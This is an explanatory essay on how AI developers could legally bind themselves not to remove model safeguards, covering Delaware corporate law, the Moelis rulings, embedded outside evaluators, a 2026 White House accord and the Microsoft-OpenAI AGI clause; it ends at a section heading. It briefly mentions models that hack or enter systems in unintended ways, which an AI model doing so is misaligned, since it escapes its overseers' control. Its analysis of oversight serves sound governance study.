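# How AI developers can legally bind themselves against removing safeguards

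## What does it take for a company to bind itself?

An artificial intelligence (AI) developer decides what its models will do and for whom. A safeguard is a technical or policy limit on either: a refusal trained into the model, a filter that blocks certain requests, monitoring of how customers use the product, or a term of use that rules out some purposes. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the ordinary case, in which a developer finds that a model is very capable at hacking or biology and makes it decline such tasks for the general public. The developer still holds the model and the code, so nothing in the technology stops it from removing a safeguard later.

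A self-binding instrument is a legal arrangement by which a company makes it impossible, unlawful or costly for itself to remove a safeguard later. Companies that want their promises believed need one, because the board that makes a promise can usually withdraw it.

Safeguards disappear in four main ways. The board, or managers acting for it, may decide to drop one. A new owner may buy the company and install directors who never made the promise to keep safeguards, or may buy only the model, without taking on the seller's promise. In a bankruptcy, the trustee, or the old management acting in a trustee's place, may remove a safeguard to raise money for creditors, since an unfiltered model may sell for more than a filtered one. Or whoever can enforce the promise may agree to release the company from it. Any of these can happen quietly, because a company can leave a filter running but raise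 the threshold at which it blocks a request, exempt one large customer, or train the next model without the filter.

### The Ulysses contract

A Ulysses contract is a promise someone makes now to keep themselves from giving in later to a temptation they foresee. The name comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and orders them to tie him to the mast and tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

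In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster defines binding oneself as making one decision now to raise the probability of a particular decision later. The earlier decision must work by setting up some process in the outside world, so a private resolution does not qualify. By that standard, a board's resolution to keep a filter forever is hardly self-binding, because it lasts only as long as the board wants it to.

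In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a party often gains in bargaining by giving up its freedom to choose, because other people will then believe its threats and promises. One of his examples is a company's "right" to be sued, without which it could not make a promise that a stranger would rely on. In later work on self-command, Schelling noted that the law gives a person no way to make an enforceable promise to himself. Whoever receives a promise can waive it, so a binding promise must be made to someone else.

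In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster withdrew much of his earlier comparison between a person who binds himself and a society that adopts a constitution, arguing that the people who write constitutions often mean to bind others. Similarly, directors who bind "the company" mostly bind their successors, who may know much more about the risks than they did. This is a good reason not to make commitments too hard to undo, and it helps explain why corporate law tends to leave power with the current board.

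### Six parts of an instrument

A self-binding instrument of any legal form has to settle what act it forbids, who outside the company holds rights under it, how anyone can detect a breach, what the remedy is, how it can be amended and how long it lasts.

The forbidden act is hard to define. A ban on "removing the filter" may not cover raising the blocking threshold or releasing a successor model without it. A usable definition would probably name a test that the filter must keep passing, such as refusing a fixed share of a secret set of requests, and would extend to copies and later versions of the model. It would also need to be loose enough to still apply as the technology changes, without leaving the company to interpret its own promise.

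The outside holder is the person or body outside management whose consent the company needs before it removes the safeguard. A holder who owns stock in the company or hopes for its business is open to the same temptation as management, unlike Ulysses' crew, who could keep him tied to the mast because they could not hear the Sirens' song.

Whether a promise deters a breach depends on both the chance of detection and the remedy. The public cannot easily see that a filter has become weaker, and the people who would know work for the company. If the holder of the promise finds out, the remedy may be a court order, a payment or a loss of control. Suppose the remedy is a payment *D*, and *p* is the probability that the holder both discovers the breach and collects. A board that cares only about money will keep the promise only if *p* × *D* exceeds what it gains by breaking it. With a gain of $2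 billion and a one-in-four chance of discovery and collection, the payment would have to exceed $8 billion.

The amendment rule sets who can change the instrument and by what vote. If the company can amend the instrument alone, it is not bound, whatever the other terms say. Duration is hard to set because nobody knows how long a given safeguard on AI will matter. A board can simply wait for a short term to expire, but a perpetual term may preserve a filter that no longer serves any purpose.

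### The corporate law behind the promise

Whether such an instrument binds the company depends heavily on corporate law, which for many large American companies is Delaware's. US courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to relations among a company, its directors and its stockholders, wherever the company has its offices.

A company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document it files with the state. The charter ranks above the bylaws, which contain the rules on meetings, elections and officers. To amend the charter, the board must propose the change and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it, unless the charter requires a larger vote. Stockholders can change the bylaws without the board, and charters commonly let the board change them too.

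Under Delaware's statute, the board manages the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Stockholders elect the directors, can usually remove them, and vote on a short list of major changes: charter amendments, most mergers, and the sale of substantially all the assets. Removing a safeguard such as a filter is not on that list, but a charter can add to it, for instance by requiring one class of shares to approve a given act in a separate vote, called a class vote.

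Directors owe the company and its stockholders fiduciary duties of loyalty and care. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess ordinary business decisions. They presume that directors who had no personal stake informed themselves and acted in good faith. The rule therefore usually protects a board whether it drops a filter or keeps one at some cost to profit because it fears lawsuits or a damaged reputation.

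Since 2013 Delaware has also offered the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a PBC. The form permits directors to favour safety over profit more than it compels them to. If they are informed and disinterested, their decision stands unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it, and only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue over it. A PBC can also give up its status. Delaware once required a two-thirds vote for this, but since 2020 the default has been a simple majority of the voting stock.

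Most disputes about these matters go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in corporate cases and sits without a jury. Appeals go to the state's Supreme Court. Chancery can award money, and it can also order a company to do something or to stop. Such orders matter a great deal here because damages cannot retrieve an unfiltered model once a buyer has a copy.

### Promises ranked by strength

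Promises to keep a safeguard differ mainly in who must agree before the company can drop them.

| Form of promise | Who can end it | What usually follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The speaker or the company, at any time | Criticism; a legal claim if the statement was misleading when made |
| Company policy | Management or the board | Much the same, with more unhappiness among staff |
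| Contract | The company and the other party together | Damages, sometimes a court order |
| Charter term | The board and the stockholders together | A court can treat the act as void |
| Right that an outsider holds | Nobody, without the outsider's consent | A court can stop the act before it happens |

The order is rough. A contract with a stubborn counterparty may outlast a charter term, since directors and stockholders who would all gain from a change can amend the charter together. The charter still ranks higher because an act that violates it has no legal force, whereas a company can often breach a contract and pay damages. An outsider's right, which may sit in a charter, contract or trust, ranks highest because someone who wouldn't share in the gain has to consent. Policies rank low because the body that writes them can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its pledge to pause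 development.

A commitment Anthropic made in September 2026 shows how the lowest rung works. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress in AI. In it he committed the company to "embedded evaluators", outside teams with ongoing, employee-like access who would verify that it follows its safety practices and commitments, and would report incidents. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and would publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company would also adopt the approach (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow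 Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

Anthropic's commitment is legally weak because it is unilateral, so no counterparty can insist on it. Amodei described it as unilateral to the company's credit. The companies settled the details afterwards, on their own terms. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that several evaluators had published an open letter opposing that kind of commercial tie. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled the standards for access, reporting and funding.

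OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls well short of an employee's. The engagements are short pilots (six people for four months in Apollo's case, six weeks in Transluce's), the assessors cannot use the company's internal chat, and none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed read the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's pledge, while OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord. On thezvi's account,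 the signed agreements are narrower than the original promise.

The companies acted on their pledges and admitted evaluators, though no law required them to. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalise, and proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators. But if a company had refused an evaluator a badge, the evaluator would have had no obvious legal claim based on the September statements.

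The White House accord of 29 September 2026 belongs in the same category. President Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of each company's board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. Trump called the document "morally binding", but it carries no legal weight, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Its text says that codifying the steps in law may make sense over time.

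The accord lacks most of the six parts. The closest it comes to forbidding an act is calling for controls against models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that it lets companies "define what counts as safety". MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reports her criticism and notes that the accord attaches no consequences to a breach. The external auditor provides some detection, but it reports to a committee of the company's own board and has no veto, so there is no outside holder. A signatory could also leave without anyone's permission. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* adds that the government gains no new power to fine a company or block a model.

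### The example company and the four tests

Stronger instruments are easier to compare when applied to one hypothetical company, a Delaware corporation with seven directors that develops and sells AI models. The company has promised to keep a filter that stops its models from helping with unlawful seizures of power, such as by planning the occupation of a parliament and its broadcasters or drafting an order to arrest judges without legal authority. Removing the filter would be worth $2 billion to the company. The customers who would pay for its removal could include a government or a faction within one, so the state may not reliably protect this safeguard.

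Without a legal instrument, the promise is very easy to break. Under Delaware's default rules, four of the seven directors make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so three votes would be enough if only four attended. The stockholders would have no vote, and the company would not have to tell anyone outside beforehand.

Four tests show how much better an instrument does. In the determined board test, all seven directors want to remove the filter and will use every legal power they have: amending documents, moving the company to another state, replacing the outside holder, and redefining the filter. An instrument passes if they still cannot remove the filter, or if removing it costs them more than the $2 billion. In the buyout test, a purchaser acquires either the whole company or only the model, and the instrument passes if the restriction binds the purchaser too. In the insolvency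 test, the company cannot pay its debts, and the restriction has to survive a legal process designed to free assets from old obligations and sell them to pay creditors.

In the agreed release, the company and the outside holder both decide, perhaps for a share of the $2 billion, that the company may remove the filter. This involves no breach, and careful drafting against cheating does not prevent it, because the parties to a bargain can ordinarily undo it together.

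## Can the parties simply agree to undo the promise?

The parties can usually agree to undo the promise, though the company will often have to pay the outside holder for a release. Any instrument whose holder might be willing to sell a release is vulnerable to renegotiation (a later agreement to change or cancel the original one).

### Clauses that forbid changes

A clause forbidding amendments may not stop the parties from amending their contract. The classic American judgment on such clauses is *Beatty v Guggenheim Exploration Co* (1919), from New York's highest court. An employee relied on his employer's oral consent, and the employer argued that their contract allowed waivers and amendments only in writing. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected that argument: "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other." On his view, a new agreement ends any earlier one that contradicts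 it, including an agreement never to make a new one. South Dakota's Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Truhe v. Turnac Group* (1999), upholding a landlord and tenant's oral cancellation of a lease that required all modifications to be in writing.

New York's legislature later overrode Cardozo on oral changes. Under section 15-301 of the state's General Obligations Law, parties whose contract requires written amendments generally need a signed document to change it. Delaware's courts will accept an oral change despite such a clause, but they require specific and direct evidence of it.

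The UK Supreme Court rejected the *Beatty* approach in *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018). Rock had a twelve-month licence to occupy MWB's offices and fell behind on its payments. It claimed that MWB's credit controller had orally agreed to a new payment schedule, but the licence required changes to be in writing. The New Law Journal reported that Lord Sumption, joined by three of the other four judges, held that courts should give effect to the formalities that parties have chosen, so the oral deal failed. International commercial law has a softer version of the rule. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, a model code quoted in the UNILEX database, a party may lose the protection of a clause requiring written changes if the other side reasonably relied on that party's conduct.

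The disagreement between the two courts hardly matters for the filter. The English rule protects a company from an employee's oral concessions, but two willing parties can still sign a one-page release.

American contract law lets the two parties to a promise give up their power to cancel it on their own. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, they can make a promise for the benefit of a third person and provide that they may not change it without that person's consent. A court should then disregard a release that only the two of them sign. But the third person can still consent, so a company that wants to be released has to bargain with that person.

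### What a release costs

Suppose the example company promises an outside holder that it will keep the filter, and agrees to pay a penalty of $500 million (*P*) if it removes the filter. Removal is worth $2 billion (*G*) to the company. The holder would lose $10 million (*L*) from the removal, perhaps in donations from supporters who leave because of it. Assume for now that a court would enforce the penalty, which is doubtful, and that both sides care only about money.

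The company can remove the filter, pay the $500 million penalty and keep $1.5 billion. It can also offer to buy a release, but it will pay no more than the $500 million a breach would cost. The holder will want at least $10 million. The price within this range depends on what the holder expects to happen if the talks fail. A holder who expects the company to remove the filter and pay the penalty will hold out for nearly $500 million, while one who thinks the company would keep the filter may accept anything above $10 million. If the holder has only a one-in-four chance of discovering a breach and collecting, the expected penalty is $125 million, and a company indifferent to risk would pay no more than that for a release.

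Raising the penalty to $8 billion lets the holder charge more for a release, but the company still ends up removing the filter. If the holder is certain to discover a breach and collect, the company will no longer break the promise. It will instead offer to buy a release, now for up to $2 billion, and the holder will still gain from any price above $10 million. If they split the surplus evenly, the company pays $1.005 billion and each side comes out $995 million ahead.

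An absolute veto leads to the same bargain. Suppose a court will stop the company from removing the filter without the holder's consent, however much the company offers in damages. That consent is worth up to $2 billion to the company and costs the holder $10 million to give, so they can still agree on a price. The holder can charge more for a veto than for a claim to $500 million because the veto is a stronger right.

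If bargaining costs nothing, the filter is safe only when both *P* and *L* exceed *G*. A drafter can write any figure for *P* into a contract, but it is much harder to find a holder who would personally lose $2 billion if the filter were removed.

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that when bargaining costs little, a right tends to end up with whoever values it most, no matter who held it first. This outcome is attractive if everyone affected takes part in the bargain, but the people who might live under a government installed with the model's help do not. If removing the safeguards exposed them to $50 billion of expected harm, the price of releasing the company from its promise would not change, because neither the company nor the holder of the promise bears that harm.

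A contract could increase *L* artificially by making the holder forfeit $3 billion to a charity if it ever agrees to a release, but the charity could waive the forfeit for a share of the proceeds. A third party added to police the charity could be paid to agree in the same way. Each extra party raises the price of a release only by its own loss and whatever more it can bargain for.

### Is it a bad thing that promises can be undone?

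*Commitment through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) showed that a contract can keep some force even when both parties are free to rewrite it, if one side knows something that the other doesn't. It considered an established firm that discourages rivals by signing a contract with its workers. The firm might later want to change the terms, but workers who can't check what it says about the business have reason to distrust the proposal, so part of the original commitment can survive.

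Private information could protect the filter in a similar way. Suppose the company thinks there is a 90% chance that the holder would lose $10 million from a release and a 10% chance that the holder is a zealot who would refuse any sum. Even the first kind of holder might refuse $11 million, posing as a zealot to get a better price. This would delay a sale and might occasionally prevent one. But with $1.99 billion to share, the company can afford to keep raising its offer, so secrecy about *L* is a weak defence.

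Christine Jolls defended stronger limits on modifying contracts in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments* (1997). A contract can protect the parties from each other, and also from a change they would both later want. A standard example is a manager whose bonus depends on results. After she has done the work but before the results come in, she may prefer a fixed sum to the risk, and her employer may be happy to offer one. But if she foresees that exchange, she has less reason to work hard. Both might have done better under a contract they could not change.

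Kevin Davis, in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts* (2006), challenged the premises behind this case for enforcing no-modification clauses and observed that courts seem reluctant to enforce them. Even if Jolls is right about managers' bonuses, her argument only partly applies to the filter, because she was concerned with changes that leave the parties themselves worse off, judged from the start. The company and the holder might both be glad from the start that a release can be sold, and the loss would fall on other people.

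The argument against an unbreakable promise is that the promise may turn out to be a mistake. The filter might refuse to help an election commission rehearse its response to a coup, or it might block a newer safeguard that works better. To use invented figures, suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the filter becomes a mistake, and that being unable to remove it would then cost society $5 billion. Otherwise the filter is still needed, but the parties would agree to remove it for money if they could, which would cost society $3 billion. An unbreakable promise then costs $1 billion on average and saves $2.4 billion. If the chance of a mistake were one in two, it would cost $2.5 billion and save $1.5 billion. The case for a permanent restriction therefore depends on how confident its drafters can be about distant circumstances. The risk of a mistake is also a reason to restrict payment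 for a release before restricting release itself, since a holder who gains nothing from a release is more likely to agree to it because the filter has become a mistake.

### Many holders who must all agree

The company could give the same right to 50 outside organisations instead of one, and require all of them to approve any release from the promise. If each would lose $10 million from the release, the company would have to pay them at least $500 million in total for their approval. It would take 200 such organisations for the combined losses to reach $2 billion.

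Requiring unanimity adds another obstacle, because each holder can demand most of the surplus for itself. Some holders may also refuse on principle. If each of the 50 holders independently had a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is only about 8%. In practice, their decisions would not be independent. The holders might share donors or lawyers, and if the rights were transferable, a customer who wanted the filter gone could gradually buy them up.

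Majority voting would destroy most of this protection. A holder that expects the release to pass expects to lose $10 million however it votes, so it has reason to accept even $1 million for its vote. If all 50 holders reason this way, the company could buy the release for $50 million, a tenth of what the holders lose together.

American bond law has a rule against this kind of pressure. Under Section 316(b) of the Trust Indenture Act of 1939, which covers many bonds sold to the public, nobody may impair a bondholder's right to receive principal and interest when due, or to sue for them, without that bondholder's consent. With narrow exceptions, a majority cannot accept a lower payment on behalf of everyone else. Because the rule is in a federal statute, the company and the majority cannot vote to remove it.

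Issuers can press reluctant bondholders without changing the payment terms. In an exit consent, for example, the company offers to exchange old bonds for new ones, but only with holders who first vote to strip protective terms from the old bonds. Anyone who refuses risks keeping a much weaker bond. In *Katz v. Oak Industries* (1986), Delaware's Court of Chancery declined to block such an offer.

Education Management, an operator of for-profit colleges, went further in its restructuring. Under the plan, secured lenders would foreclose on the company's assets and sell them to a new subsidiary. Bondholders who agreed would receive shares. Marblegate, a bondholder that refused, would keep its right to payment, but from a company with no assets left. In *Marblegate Asset Management v. Education Management Finance Corp.* (2017), a federal appeals court held by two votes to one that section 316(b)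 did not forbid the plan, because it forbids only changes to a bond's core payment terms without the holder's consent.

Section 316(b) protects payments on bonds, so a company would have to copy its unanimity rule into a contract about the filter. The company could then easily use the *Marblegate* tactic, leaving the promise and all 50 holders' rights unchanged but transferring the model to an affiliate that had never made the promise. Requiring every holder's consent to an amendment is therefore of limited use unless the contract also covers transfers and the affiliate itself is bound.

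### Holders who cannot take payment, and delays

A more direct way to prevent the bargain is to bar the holder from accepting anything in return for a release. The company then cannot split the $2 billion with the holder, and a holder who would lose $10 million by granting one has a financial reason to refuse.

A ban on paying the holder for a release is difficult to draft because payment is hard to define. The company could fund research at a friendly university, hire the holder's director two years later, or give a large contract to an organisation whose work the holder admires. The ban is also hard to enforce, because the company and the holder are the parties most likely to know about a forbidden payment and neither would want to report it. If the ban is only a term of their contract, they can also cancel it when they sign the release. The ban works better as a duty that the holder owes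 to somebody else. Trustees are the usual example, since they cannot sell a release for their own benefit. Even then, the company may persuade an honest holder to release it from the promise for nothing.

With a delay period, a release takes effect only after, say, twelve months' public notice. This does little to weaken a financial incentive. At a discount rate of 10%, waiting a year reduces the present value of a $2 billion gain to about $1.82 billion, still far more than the holder's loss. Delay is more effective when the incentive is short-lived, as when a faction wants help seizing a parliament this month. It also gives staff, journalists and legislators time to object.

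But the parties can agree to waive the delay unless someone else has the right to insist on it. The company might also give notice every January that it may remove the filter the following January, so that it never has to wait a full year after deciding to do so. To prevent this, the parties could require each notice to name a specific change and expire soon after the waiting period ends.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

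Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated away the best-known contractual limit in AI. When Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, the companies agreed to treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently from earlier technology. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (techyes, 2026) reports that their contract, made public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft's intellectual property licences and other commercial terms would not cover the resulting system.

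OpenAI was the holder of this limit, and Microsoft wanted a release. The right gave OpenAI bargaining power whether or not the board ever used it. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely (Fortune, 2025). Some Microsoft executives had considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Futurism, but the company was far behind in AI in 2019 and accepted it.

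OpenAI and Microsoft narrowed the AGI clause before they removed it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information on an undisclosed 2023 agreement, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This change benefited Microsoft by making the clause much harder to trigger. It is unclear what OpenAI received in return, though Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment that year. The Decoder, also citing The Information, reported that a source expected Microsoft to have access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI.

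Two published renegotiations followed. OpenAI (2025) announced the first on 28 October 2025, and OpenAI (2026) announced the second on 27 April 2026.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What AGI still affected | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its revenue share, and its access to research methods if AGI came before 2030 | None of the published terms |
| What Microsoft received | Rights to models and products through 2032, including after AGI; a stake of roughly 27%; $250 billion of new orders for its Azure cloud; freedom to pursue AGI without OpenAI | Revenue payments through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress; an end to its own payments to OpenAI |
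| What OpenAI received | Microsoft's support for its restructuring; an end to Microsoft's right of first refusal on computing; freedom to develop some products with others | Freedom to sell through any cloud provider; a cap on its payments; an end to Microsoft's exclusive licence |

By October 2025, Microsoft had secured the access that the original clause would have denied it. The agreement added an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI, which also protected Microsoft by taking the final decision away from OpenAI's board. In February 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement on OpenAI's website that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but they removed the clause two months later.

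The immediate cause was commercial. OpenAI wanted to sell products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft feared this would violate their existing contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft had hinted at a dispute but had not taken legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). A person familiar with Microsoft's position said in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty."

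A column in The Daily Star, *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, argued that the trigger was neither concrete nor easy to observe, since it left open which humans a system had to outperform and whether anyone could measure this before deployment. With billions of dollars at stake, the two companies had good reason to replace such a vague term. But OpenAI had presented AGI as something that should benefit all of humanity, and nobody representing that wider interest had a contractual right to refuse the change. Nor did the expert panel, whose published role was to verify a declaration of AGI. After April, as Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) points out, there was no panel and OpenAI had no formal obligation to announce AGI at all.

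## How much power can a board sign away?

A veto must be valid to bind the company, even if its holder would never sell a release. Delaware law limits how much of its authority a board can give to others, and the limit depends largely on which document contains the promise. If the example company's charter gave someone a veto over removing its filter, the veto would probably be valid. If the same veto were in a contract, its validity would have been in serious doubt until 2024, and for some holders it still is.

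### The board's power and the charter exception

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute (*General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*) puts the board in charge of managing the company and allows exceptions only in the statute itself or the charter. The charter can name other people to exercise some of the board's power instead of the directors. Section 141(a) makes no similar exception for contracts.

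The difference matters to stockholders because a board can sign a contract quickly, without the vote that a charter amendment needs. Anyone who buys shares later can also read the charter in the state's files.

But nearly every contract limits what the board can do. A company may agree to buy all its chips from one supplier, or to pay no dividend until it repays a loan. Nobody thinks these promises violate section 141(a), so courts need a way to tell them apart from contracts that hand over management of the company.

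### The veto rights of Ken Moelis

The leading dispute concerns Moelis & Company, an investment bank. In 2014, one day before its shares began trading, the company signed an agreement with its founder and chief executive, Ken Moelis. The agreement required the board to get his written consent before taking any of 18 kinds of action, which covered almost everything a board can do. The board also had to recommend his candidates for a majority of its seats and give them a proportionate share of seats on every committee.

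At the initial public offering, Moelis held 96.8% of the voting power, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026), so he hardly needed a contract to control the company. The agreement mattered more once his voting power fell below half. A pension fund that had bought shares in November 2014 sued in March 2023.

In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery applied a two-step test. He first asked whether the agreement was an internal governance arrangement or an ordinary commercial contract. Only a governance arrangement had to satisfy section 141(a). He then asked whether it substantially restricted the directors' freedom to use their own judgment in managing the company, a standard from *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956).

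The first step uses seven factors to distinguish governance arrangements from commercial contracts. Potter Anderson's *Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis* explains that governance arrangements usually rest on a provision of the corporation statute and that their counterparties are usually insiders, such as officers or stockholders. These arrangements also set terms for how the insiders will use corporate power. A commercial contract has an underlying exchange, such as a loan or a supply of goods, and any limits on the board help protect that exchange. The last two factors are the remedy and the duration. Someone who holds a governance right usually wants a court order more than damages, and the company often has no way to end the arrangement.

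The company argued that no court could draw this line, because all contracts restrict boards to some degree. Laster compared the argument to the old puzzle about how many grains of wheat make a heap. He reasoned that people can recognise a heap without knowing exactly where it begins, and that courts make such distinctions all the time. The Moelis agreement was an easy case because it accompanied no commercial deal, had no fixed end and gave the board no right to terminate it.

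Laster struck down the 18 consent rights as a group. He also struck down the founder's control over committees and several terms on board seats, but let the founder keep the right to propose candidates. The company had argued that the consent rights were only vetoes, but Laster replied that 18 vetoes would leave the board just as dependent on the founder.

Because the judge in Moelis assessed the consent rights only as a group, he left open whether a smaller set would be valid. A veto over one filter is much narrower than the Moelis agreement, since the example company's directors could still choose its products, prices, executives and investors. But a contract made solely to give an outsider this veto has no underlying exchange to protect, and a court might not regard the filter as a minor matter of management if it is worth $2 billion.

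Laster also observed that Moelis could have obtained most of these rights through the charter. Even after the company went public, the board could have used authority the charter already gave it to issue him preferred stock with many of the same powers.

### Void and voidable terms

The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision on 20 January 2026 without deciding whether the agreement violated section 141(a). The deciding issue was whether the disputed terms, if unlawful, were void or only voidable.

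A void act has no legal effect from the start. Nobody can ratify it later, and a challenger does not lose the right to sue by waiting. A voidable act remains effective unless someone entitled to object does so in time, and ratification can make it fully valid. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* how the court distinguished the two. The court asked whether the company could have achieved the same result by any lawful means, even one it did not use. Since a charter amendment could have given Moelis the same rights, the terms were at most voidable.

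This allowed the company to rely on laches, a defence against a claimant who has waited unreasonably long to sue. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Controversial Moelis Decision* reports that the judges borrowed the three-year limit from Delaware's statute of limitations and held that the claim arose in 2014, when the company signed the agreement. They rejected Laster's view that the agreement was a continuing violation that stockholders could challenge at any time. The fund lost because it had waited more than eight years after buying its shares. The court also cancelled a $6 million award for the fund's lawyers.

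A safety covenant would benefit from this ruling. If the example company signs one, tells its stockholders and keeps it for four years, a stockholder who then wants the $2 billion will probably be too late to challenge the covenant on its face. Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* adds that full disclosure when the company adopts an agreement will likely start the time limit for suing, so a secret covenant would be less secure. The company could also secure the covenant sooner by asking its stockholders to ratify it.

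It is less clear that delay would stop the company from disputing the covenant. The fund was a plaintiff attacking an agreement that the company wanted to keep. Here, the outside holder would be suing the company for removing the filter, and the company would argue in its defence that the covenant was never valid. Time limits generally bar old claims more readily than old defences.

### What section 122(18) permits

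Delaware's legislature added section 122(18) to the corporation statute in July 2024, before the Moelis appeal was decided. The provision took effect on 1 August and applied to existing contracts, but not to lawsuits already under way, so the Moelis case continued under the old law.

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers* allows a company, despite § 141(a), to contract with current or prospective stockholders, or with people who own stock through someone else, as long as they contract in that capacity. The company can promise never to take a named action, or to take one only with the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies". It can also promise that it, or others such as its directors, will act in a certain way. A promise to keep the filter unless an outside holder agrees to its removal fits these words easily.

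The company must receive something in return, and the board sets the minimum. The stockholder can meet it by doing something or by refraining from doing something. For example, a safety body might pay a small sum for a share and agree to test the filter every quarter. According to the official summary of the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 313* (2024), the bill that created the provision, the section does not validate arrangements for which the company received nothing.

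Several limits remain:

- A promise is unenforceable to the extent that it conflicts with the company's charter, or would break Delaware law if the charter contained it. A general statement in the charter that the board manages the company does not create a conflict, but a charter can deny the company the power to make such contracts.
- The section authorises remedies only against the company. It does not allow a contract to bind directors as parties or make them pay for a breach.
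- Where the statute requires a stockholder vote, such as for most mergers, the company still needs that vote, whatever it has promised.
- Directors keep their fiduciary duties when they sign the contract and when they later decide whether to honour it.

The ban on remedies against directors makes the section a weaker way for a company to bind itself, because seven directors who want to remove the filter would risk only the company's money under such a contract.

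The first limit may also leave the company a way out. The statute does not specify whether a promise must agree with the charter only when the company makes it or for as long as it lasts. If the board and a majority of stockholders later amended the charter to deny the company any power to restrict its own models by contract, the company could argue that its covenant conflicts with the charter and is unenforceable. A court might well refuse to let the company escape its bargain this way, but a careful holder of the covenant would want protection in the charter too.

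### A safety body with no stock

A safety body that owns no stock and does not plan to buy any cannot be the counterparty under section 122(18). According to the legislature's summary, contracts with such parties fall under section 122(13), the general power to make contracts. That provision does not override section 141(a), so a court could still apply the *Moelis* test. The body would have a better case if its veto protected a real exchange, such as licensing its secret test questions to the company on condition that the filter keeps passing the test.

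The safety body could also hold the power of consent without being a party to the contract. The statute lets a company require approval from "persons or bodies", which include directors and stockholders but are not limited to them. The example company could therefore make the contract with an investor and require the safety body's consent before the filter is removed. But the company and the investor might then cancel the contract together, unless the contract gives the safety body an enforceable right to object.

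Selling the safety body one share would be simpler. Section 122(18) sets no minimum holding and covers prospective stockholders, so the body could sign the contract and buy the share at the same time. An opponent would argue that a body that buys one share only to obtain a veto is not contracting as a stockholder. The section's wording gives that argument some support, although many investors buy stock partly for the control rights. One share would probably solve the section 141(a) problem, but the directors would still have to justify the deal under their fiduciary duties. The contract should specify what happens to the veto if the body later sells or loses its share.

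### Why professors and judges objected

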